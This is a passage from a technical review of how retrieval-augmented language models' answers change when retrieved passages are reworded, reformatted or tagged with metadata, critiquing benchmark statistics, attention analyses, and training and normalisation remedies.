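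SIG_Wiki provides a second piece of evidence. Llama-3.1-8B should have scored 0% there, since its own failures helped determine the selection, but it scored between 10% and 24% on every family except metadata. If those scores came from a fresh run, between 76% and 90% of the earlier changes happened again, so most of them are repeatable. But a pair with even odds of changing would also change again half the time, so almost half of the selected pairs in the format family, where 24% failed to repeat, could be of that kind.

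The same reasoning can't explain the 94% on metadata, because chance would have to undo nearly all of the earlier changes. There may not have been enough suitable pairs. Adding a date changed correctness in about one pair in 20 for each reader. If the two readers failed independently, correctness would change for both on only 30 to 40 of the roughly 15,000 golden pairs, and the benchmark needed 100. Readers tend to fail on the same passages, so the real number is probably higher, but the researchers may still have added ordinary pairs to reach 100.

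The comparison may also have changed between selection and testing. If the selection compared plain text with an HTML page that had a date, it would have picked up failures caused by HTML. A later test that compared HTML pages with and without the date would find few of those failures. Either mistake would produce a score close to the 95% that Llama averages on unselected metadata pairs. Yang and colleagues say they have released their code and data, so repeating the selection should show which explanation is right, if either is.

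### Many pairs from one question

SURE's 11,037 pairs for known questions, golden passages and HTML come from at most 500 questions, or about 22 pairs each. If one of Mistral's answers about the Millennium Falcon changes, its answers from other passages about the ship may well change too. Extra pairs from the same question then add less information than pairs from new questions would. With n pairs in total and m for each question, the usual approximation is

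effective number of pairs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ, the correlation between pairs from the same question, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always change together. The true value for SURE isn't known. At ρ = 0.1, the 11,037 pairs are worth about 3,550 independent ones, and at ρ = 0.3 about 1,500.

HTML's harm to Mistral remains significant after this correction. Even at ρ = 0.3, the 5.6-point drop is about six standard errors from zero. Llama's 1.4-point gain from simpler wording is less certain: it is 2.9 standard errors from zero if every pair is independent, but only 1.8 at ρ = 0.1, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The claim that an edit can help a reader therefore rests mainly on larger gains, such as Llama's 3.1-point gain with Markdown.

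Researchers also reuse the same questions across studies. SURE, Mazuryk and colleagues, and Ross and colleagues all drew on Natural Questions, so agreement among them is weak evidence about other kinds of question. Some of the tools were also trained on this dataset. Ross and colleagues tested a program that cuts a page roughly in half by keeping the sentences most relevant to the question, and it kept the answer in 96.9% of cases. Its sentence scorer was trained on Natural Questions, and they warn that it might do worse on other queries.

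### Why two careful studies seem to disagree

Yang and colleagues conclude that spurious features are a widespread problem, while Ross and colleagues conclude that wording and structure have limited effect as long as the answer remains in the text. The two studies differ in almost every choice discussed above.

| | SURE | Five-page study |
|---|---|---|
| Text for each question | One 100-word passage | Five Wikipedia pages or versions of them |
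| Text with the answer | Any passage containing an accepted string | At least one page that annotators linked to the answer |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0 |
| Scoring | String matching | A language model as judge |
| Main measure | Share of pairs whose correctness changes | Total accuracy |

The last row explains most of the disagreement. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B as a reader and gave it paraphrases written by a larger Llama model. Its accuracy rose by 1.8 points in SURE, on known questions with golden passages, and fell by 0.2 points in the other study. Both changes are small, but the paraphrases in SURE turned some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, affecting 13.6% of the answers in total.

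Ross and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed between the original pages and each other version, but their significance tests give some idea. They used McNemar's test, which looks only at questions whose correctness changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A given difference in accuracy is significant if few answers changed, and not significant if many changed in both directions. A non-significant result therefore sets a minimum for the number of changes.

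When Llama's lists of facts replaced the original pages, Mistral-Nemo's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 72.4%, a net loss of about 36 questions out of 2,391. The difference was not statistically significant. For a loss of that size not to be significant, at least 280 or so answers must have changed, about 12% of the total, allowing for rounding and the usual small correction to the test. For Gemma 3 12B with Gemma's paraphrases, where accuracy fell by 1.2 points, the same calculation shows that at least 7% of answers changed.

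These minimums are close to SURE's rates of change, though the answers may have changed for other reasons. An inconsistent judge would add to them. Mistral-Nemo also had the most trouble of any reader with several pages at once. For the other readers and most versions of the pages, the differences in accuracy are too small for the calculation to show much.

In one breakdown from the study, Qwen with the original pages correctly answered 1,076 questions that it had got wrong from memory, and got 88 wrong that it had known. With short summaries written for each question, it gained 1,052 correct answers and lost 78. The two totals differ by only 14, but at least 34 answers must have changed between right and wrong: at least 24 among the questions Qwen had got wrong from memory, and at least 10 among those it had known.

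The factors in the other rows of the table probably matter too. Full pages averaged 3,851 tokens before the researchers shortened the longest ones, so one badly reworded sentence probably does less damage, as with the Bing documents. The study also left out the HTML and JSON edits, which lowered accuracy most in SURE.

Ross and colleagues raise a similar puzzle about prompt templates, where small formatting changes can have large effects. They suggest that readers may treat instructions and retrieved text differently. The experiments with random passages are consistent with this, because rewording the instruction changed scores by many points, while rewording every page barely changed them.

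Which study is more useful depends on the decision. A developer choosing between prose and lists for a whole collection can rely on total accuracy, and the choice seems to matter little. Somebody who asks a single medical question has more reason to worry about the share of answers that change, because getting someone else's question right doesn't make up for getting theirs wrong.

### A sounder protocol

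A better experiment would start by running every unedited prompt at least twice. The share of answers that change between identical runs is the baseline, and an edit has a demonstrated effect only to the extent that it changes more answers than that. SURE ran each original passage and up to 15 edited versions, so running the originals again would add only about 6% more runs. The metadata edits need a separate baseline, from rerunning the HTML page without the tag.

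The scoring should count each response as right, wrong or a refusal, so that a table of responses before and after the edit has nine cells instead of four. Running the same pairs with an instruction that doesn't mention refusal would help to identify why HTML harms golden passages. If the harm disappeared, it probably came from refusals, but if it remained, the markup would more likely be interfering with reading.

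Comparisons should be paired, because the same question and passage appear in both conditions, and the analysis should treat the question as the unit. For question i with mᵢ pairs, let

dᵢ = (winsᵢ − lossesᵢ) / mᵢ

The average of dᵢ over the N questions estimates the change in accuracy, and its standard error is the standard deviation of dᵢ divided by √N. Averaging this way gives every question the same weight, whether it has one golden passage or 60. The same calculation works for the share of answers that change, after subtracting, for each question, the share that changes in the unedited reruns.

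## Experiments on causes and remedies

When an edit to a passage changed the reader model's answer, Yang and colleagues looked for a difference in attention between the runs with the original and edited passages. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens while processing a later one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can draw on.

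They measured the weight that runs from the last token of the question to the tokens of the correct answer in the passage. In the Millennium Falcon example, this is the weight from "solo" to "Lando Calrissian". If A is the average weight on the answer, the attention shift is

ΔA = |A(original) − A(edited)|

The examples came from SIG_Wiki, the benchmark of hard pairs, and there were apparently 50 for each outcome. All values in the table are in units of 10⁻⁵.

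| Outcome of the edit | Weight before | Weight after | Mean shift (ΔA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness unchanged | 40.3 | 38.2 | 6.52 |
| Wrong, then right (win) | 46.5 | 47.9 | 9.94 |
| Right, then wrong (lose) | 51.3 | 48.4 | 11.5 |

Attention shifted more when correctness changed. A t-test comparing the unchanged cases with the other two groups combined gives p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

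The direction of the shifts is less informative than it looks. Yang and colleagues point to a clear decrease in the weight given to the answer in the lose cases, which works out at 5.7%, but the weight also fell by 5.2% in the unchanged cases. After the edit, readers still gave the answer slightly more weight in the lose cases, where they all answered incorrectly, than in the win cases, where they all answered correctly.

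The unchanged group may also contain a different mix of edits from the other groups. SIG_Wiki was supposed to consist of pairs on which both small readers' outcomes had changed, so unchanged cases should be scarce. Yang and colleagues don't name the model in this analysis, but if it was Llama-3.1-8B, its scores on the benchmark imply about 580 unchanged pairs. Roughly 64% of those would be metadata edits, compared with under 3% of the changed pairs. Adding a date tag leaves the sentence with the answer untouched, so it would probably shift attention less than a paraphrase does, whether or not the outcome changed. Comparing outcomes within a single type of edit would remove this problem.

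Averaging over heads can hide changes in the ones that matter. *DySCO* (2026) describes "retrieval heads", which concentrate on a word in the context as the model copies it, and reports that they make up less than 5% of all heads. *AttnComp* (2025) found that certain heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B give noticeably more weight to relevant evidence. If ten heads in a model with 1,000 lower their weight on the answer from 0.02 to 0.01, the average falls by 0.0001, the same as if every head had lowered its weight by 0.0001. Yang and colleagues don't specify which heads or layers they averaged.

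Even a cleaner measurement of this kind would show only an association between attention and wrong answers. A paraphrase might move Calrissian's name into a subordinate clause, which lowers the attention it receives, and also put Han Solo's name where an owner's name usually goes. The second change could produce the wrong answer by itself. To find out whether attention affects the answer, an experimenter has to change the attention without changing the passage.

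### Intervening inside the model

The standard method is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the internal values at one layer and position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", those values were enough to produce the change.

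The same procedure would suit the indium question, which a reader answered correctly from JSON and wrongly from Markdown. The experimenter would run the Markdown prompt with some values copied from the JSON run and see whether the answer changed from 59 to 49. The passages differ in length, which misaligns their tokens. Copying values at the question's tokens would avoid this problem, because the question comes after the passage and is identical in both prompts.

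*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) applies patching to a related problem, multiple-choice answers that change when the prompt contains a cue such as a suggested answer. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads with those from the prompt without the cue reversed 17 of 76 changed answers (22%), which is causal evidence that these heads carry some of the cue's influence. The paper also identifies heads that had a large effect on the answer but attended mostly to tokens other than the cue, so an analysis of attention to the cue alone would miss them.

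Another of its techniques could test Yang and colleagues' explanation almost directly. The experimenter multiplies a head's attention weights on chosen tokens by a factor λ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Doing this to the answer tokens in an HTML passage would show whether restoring the lost attention also restores the right answer. If it didn't, the drop in attention would probably not be the cause of the error.

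Experiments that replace a model's internal values, known as patching, also need a control, because the replacement can disturb the model wherever it happens. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of instructions placed before a task, patches the five layers that the instruction changed most, then the five it changed least, and requires the first set to affect the output more. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results can vary with the choice of prompts, the size of the patched component and the measure of success. A result from one format and one question would therefore be weak evidence.

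Research on the internals of retrieve-then-read systems has mostly studied problems other than spurious features. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes explanatory studies of poisoned or misleading text, where the problem is the content of the text rather than its form. *Stable-RAG* (2026) is closer to the topic because it examines passage order. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave reader models the same five passages in all 120 possible orders and grouped the resulting internal states by similarity. For Llama-3-8B, the groups matched the final answers moderately well at layer 8 (F1 69.3) and better at layer 32 (F1 83.9).

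This suggests that the runs diverge gradually as the passages move through the network. But the last layer determines the next token, so states that lead to different answers have to separate by that layer. The grouping doesn't show why they separate.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

If small readers are sensitive to form because they are poor at comprehension, larger readers should be less sensitive. Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Robustness generally rose with size up to 32 billion. Between 32 and 72 billion, it fell for style, paraphrases and sentence order, but not for format or metadata. Robustness to metadata was high at every size.

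The results for the smallest models are hard to interpret without accuracy figures, because frequent wrong answers inflate the robustness rate. The real improvement with size may therefore be larger than the curve shows. The drop in robustness at the largest sizes comes from one family of models, with no repeated runs. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, did well on every family of edits, so the largest models do not always get worse.

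Older work on explicit noise also found some progress alongside remaining failures. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) asked reader models to reply "unanswerable" when none of five retrieved passages contained the answer. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did so 2.8% of the time and the 70-billion version 17.4%. A small Gemma model reached 52.4%, but it also refused 28.6% of the questions that the passages did answer, so its higher score may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

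Yang and colleagues also tried having the reader model reason before it answers. They tested Chain-of-Note, a prompting method in which the model first writes out its reasoning about the retrieved text, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3. The table shows robustness rates on SIG_Wiki.

| Family of edits | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B with Chain-of-Note | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
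|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 78.5% | 74.0% | 96.5% | 84.5% |
| Paraphrase | 76.0% | 81.7% | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| Sentence order | 88.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% | 83.3% |
| Format | 92.5% | 84.8% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Metadata | 95.0% | 91.0% | 96.5% | 87.5% |

Chain-of-Note lowered robustness for four families and raised it for paraphrases. Each family had a few hundred pairs, so the changes for style and paraphrases could be due to chance, but the 22-point fall for sentence order could not. That fall may have occurred because notes on a shuffled passage follow its order and mix up who did what, though Yang and colleagues don't examine the notes.

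DeepSeek-R1 scored below DeepSeek-V3 on all five families, and the paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning can't effectively improve robustness. But most of the changes in R1's correctness may have come from variation between runs. Its correctness changed in 12.5% of the metadata pairs, where the edit is usually harmless, and in 12.7% to 16.7% of the pairs in the other families, which are similar rates for such different edits. A reasoning model samples hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers, and a small difference early on can lead to a different answer. Running the unedited prompts twice would show whether this explains the changes. Variation between runs would still be a problem for users, but cleaning up the passages wouldn't fix it.

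These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models from the same families on hard mathematics, science and programming tasks. Retrieved documents helped the instruction-tuned models modestly, while the reasoning models often gained little or got worse. A model that makes less use of a passage might be less affected by its form, but the study didn't vary the form of its documents, and its tasks require much more than finding a name in a paragraph.

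### Turning edited pairs into training data

The pairs that expose a reader's failures can also be used to train it. Yang and colleagues selected cases in which an edit had changed whether the answer was correct. Each case has a question, a right answer, a wrong answer, and the original and edited versions of the golden passage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on these cases in two ways.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a given response. The indium question yields two training examples. One has the JSON passage in its prompt and the other has the Markdown passage, and the target response in both is "49". If y⁺ is the right answer, the loss for the pair is

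L = −log p(y⁺ | I, G, Q) − log p(y⁺ | I, g(G), Q)

The second is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model to favour one response over another. The prompts are the same, but each example now has "49" as the preferred answer and "59" as the rejected one, written y⁻. For each prompt P, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|P)/π₀(y⁺|P) − log π(y⁻|P)/π₀(y⁻|P) ] )

Here π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the bracketed term. Suppose the starting model gives "49" a probability of 0.3 and "59" a probability of 0.5 from the Markdown passage, and training moves these to 0.6 and 0.2. The bracketed term rises from 0 to log 2 − log 0.4, which is about 1.61. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62.

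The table gives robustness rates before and after training.

| | Style | Paraphrase | Sentence order | Format | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG_Wiki, before | 10.0% | 15.5% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 94.0% |
| SIG_Wiki, fine-tuning | 96.5% | 94.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SIG_Wiki, DPO | 96.5% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Bing documents, before | 87.5% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 97.0% |
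| Bing documents, fine-tuning | 88.5% | 91.5% | 95.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% |
| Bing documents, DPO | 94.5% | 94.5% | 97.3% | 95.8% | 98.0% |

The jump from 10.0% to 96.5% for style overstates the benefit of both methods. The SIG_Wiki pairs were selected partly because this model failed on them, so its starting score was bound to be low. On an ordinary sample of Wikipedia passages, its robustness to style edits was already about 84%.

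The training and test sets may also share questions. The published rates imply that Llama's answers switched between correct and incorrect on about 19,700 golden pairs in SURE, enough for some 39,000 training examples at two per pair. Yang and colleagues trained on over 30,000. If those examples came from the same pool, they used about three quarters of it, and many of the test questions almost certainly appeared in training with their answers. A model that has memorised an answer such as "49" can give it without reading the passage, whatever the format.

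Neither loss compares the reader's answers to the two versions. Both simply push towards the right answer each time. If a and b are the model's accuracy on the original and edited passages,

robustness ≥ a + b − 1

so a model that scores 98% on both is at least 96% robust, even if it learned nothing about format. Yang and colleagues report no accuracy after training, which leaves the explanation open.

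The Bing documents are a better test because the questions and texts are new and the pairs are a random sample. Fine-tuning raised style robustness from 87.5% to 88.5%, or two pairs out of 200, and slightly lowered paraphrase robustness. DPO raised style robustness to 94.5%. Averaged over the five families, robustness rose from 92.4% to 94.1% with fine-tuning and to 96.0% with DPO. The improvement is useful but much smaller than the one on SIG_Wiki. The types of edit were the same as before, so the test doesn't show whether training helps with types that weren't in the training data, such as misspellings or an unfamiliar page layout.

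Training the reader model doesn't slow down its answers afterwards, but it requires access to the model's parameters. Yang and colleagues updated all of them, using eight large GPUs. A model trained to give the same answer whatever a document's timestamp may also ignore the date when it matters, such as when a question asks who currently holds an office. Yang and colleagues report no test of their trained models on such questions.

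### Rewarding consistent answers

Zhang and colleagues built their training data from the 120 orders of five passages. If the reader was right in some orders and wrong in others, they used its most frequent right answer as the preferred response and its most frequent wrong answer as the rejected one. If it was wrong in every order and no passage contained the answer, the preferred response was "I don't know".

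The method raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on three question sets from 45.7% to 52.3%, and Qwen3-8B's from 48.1% to 50.3%. Most of Llama's gain seems to come from preference training in general, since standard DPO, which doesn't use the different orders, raised Llama's average to 50.3%. Using the orders added about two points. The method did worse than standard DPO in one of the six comparisons.

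Sensitivity to passage order remained high. Zhang and colleagues fixed the passage containing the answer in one position and counted how often rearranging the others produced a wrong answer. The rate fell from 50.8% to 28.3% when that passage came first, but only from 84.4% to 73.0% when it came last.

Two of their other results are relevant to SURE's training data. Plain supervised fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 45.7% to 42.1% for Llama and from 48.1% to 41.2% for Qwen, so a developer should check accuracy along with robustness. And when they left out the "I don't know" examples, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the questions that it couldn't answer and had no evidence for, down from 21.8%. Yang and colleagues' training examples all have golden passages and a right answer, so training on them could make a reader answer more often when the passage contains nothing useful. Their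 robustness rates on golden passages can't show whether this happens.

The approach takes a lot of computation to prepare. Each training question needs 120 runs, so 10,000 questions need 1.2 million. Grouping the internal states leaves only a few answers per question to write out and check, which Zhang and colleagues say cuts annotation costs about threefold. Extending the method from the order of the passages to their form would require many more runs. With 15 edits plus the original for each of five passages, a single question has 16⁵ combinations, or just over a million, so a developer would have to sample them.

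A more direct approach is to reward agreement itself, as *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) does for reworded questions. The reader answers several wordings of a question, and training rewards each answer for its similarity to the others, measured by BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. Agreement alone would also reward a reader that gives the same wrong answer every time, so the training gives equal weight to accuracy. The same reward could apply to several forms of one passage, but the published experiments vary only the question.

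### Converting every passage to one format

A system can also remove the variation before the reader sees it. Let n be a program that converts any passage to a standard form. If

n(g(G)) = n(G)

for some edit g, then the reader receives an identical prompt with or without the edit, and only random sampling can change its answer. For markup this is feasible. A program that strips tags can recover the same words from the HTML, JSON and Markdown versions of the indium passage. It can't restore shuffled sentences to their original order with certainty, and a language model asked to rewrite two paraphrases in a standard style will usually produce two different texts.

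Judging by the losses from HTML in SURE, stripping the tags should recover six to eight points of accuracy in a system that passes raw HTML to Mistral or Llama. The best standard format may depend on the reader model, since Llama did even better with Markdown. As discussed earlier, it is disputed whether larger pages should keep some of their HTML.

Rewriting the words as well appears to help little, since paraphrases and lists of facts rarely improved accuracy in the experiment by Ross and colleagues. However, they tested only Wikipedia pages. The main reason to convert documents to a standard form is to make answers more consistent when the same facts appear in different forms, and the experiment didn't measure this effect.

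The time needed to answer a question depends partly on when the text is converted. A system can paraphrase or summarise its whole collection in advance, and shorter text then saves time on every question. Ross and colleagues' reader models took about nine seconds to begin answering from the original pages, and general summaries roughly halved that. Summaries written for each question took about 59 seconds to produce, although processing the five pages in parallel would be faster. A 12-billion-parameter model wrote summaries as useful as those from a 27-billion one in about half the time. When a 4-billion model wrote the summaries, Qwen's accuracy fell from about 78% to 71%. With a 1-billion model it fell to 51%, not far above the 40% that Qwen scored from memory.

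Conversion can also destroy information. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models reason less well over structured documents after they are flattened to plain text. It also reports that VisRAG, which treats each page as an image, improves question answering by up to 40% over text-only systems. That figure includes any improvement in finding the right page, as well as in answering from it. A converter that drops the page header would also remove the publication date and the publisher's name, which some questions require.

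One compromise is to standardise these details instead of deleting them, by always putting the date and publisher in the same labelled fields and giving every table the same layout. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ross and colleagues tested such a format in their experiments, so its effect on accuracy and consistency has yet to be measured.

### Answering from several versions

The last option is to let the passage vary and combine the answers. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, combine three sources: the full prompt, a short snippet from the retrieved text, and the model's memory. At each token, the probability of a candidate v is

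p(v) ∝ p_full(v) · [ p_snippet(v) / p_memory(v) ]^λ

A positive λ moves the answer towards the snippet and a negative one towards memory. Suppose the full prompt gives two candidate answers equal probability, while the snippet gives them 80% and 20% and memory gives them 40% and 60%. Setting λ to 0.5 raises the first candidate's probability from 50% to 71%. The system sets λ from the user's instruction and from how confident and reliable each source appears, and keeps it near zero when the snippet and memory agree.

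Jin and colleagues report gains of up to 65.4 percentage points over ordinary retrieval when the retrieved text was false and the user had asked for the true answer. They did not test changes of form, such as awkward markup. The method might still help with these, because its memory prompts contain no such markup, but a reader that answers from memory loses the benefit of retrieval. The method also has to compute probabilities for up to five prompts, three of them for the memory component.

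A simpler scheme would have the reader answer from both the original passage and a paraphrase, then choose between the two answers. In SURE, Mistral answered 71.8% of known questions correctly from the original golden passages and another 6.5% only from the paraphrase, so even a perfect way of choosing would reach only 78.3%, and a real one would sometimes pick the wrong answer. The reader would also have to process every passage twice, and a much larger model would have to write the paraphrase unless the system had prepared one in advance.
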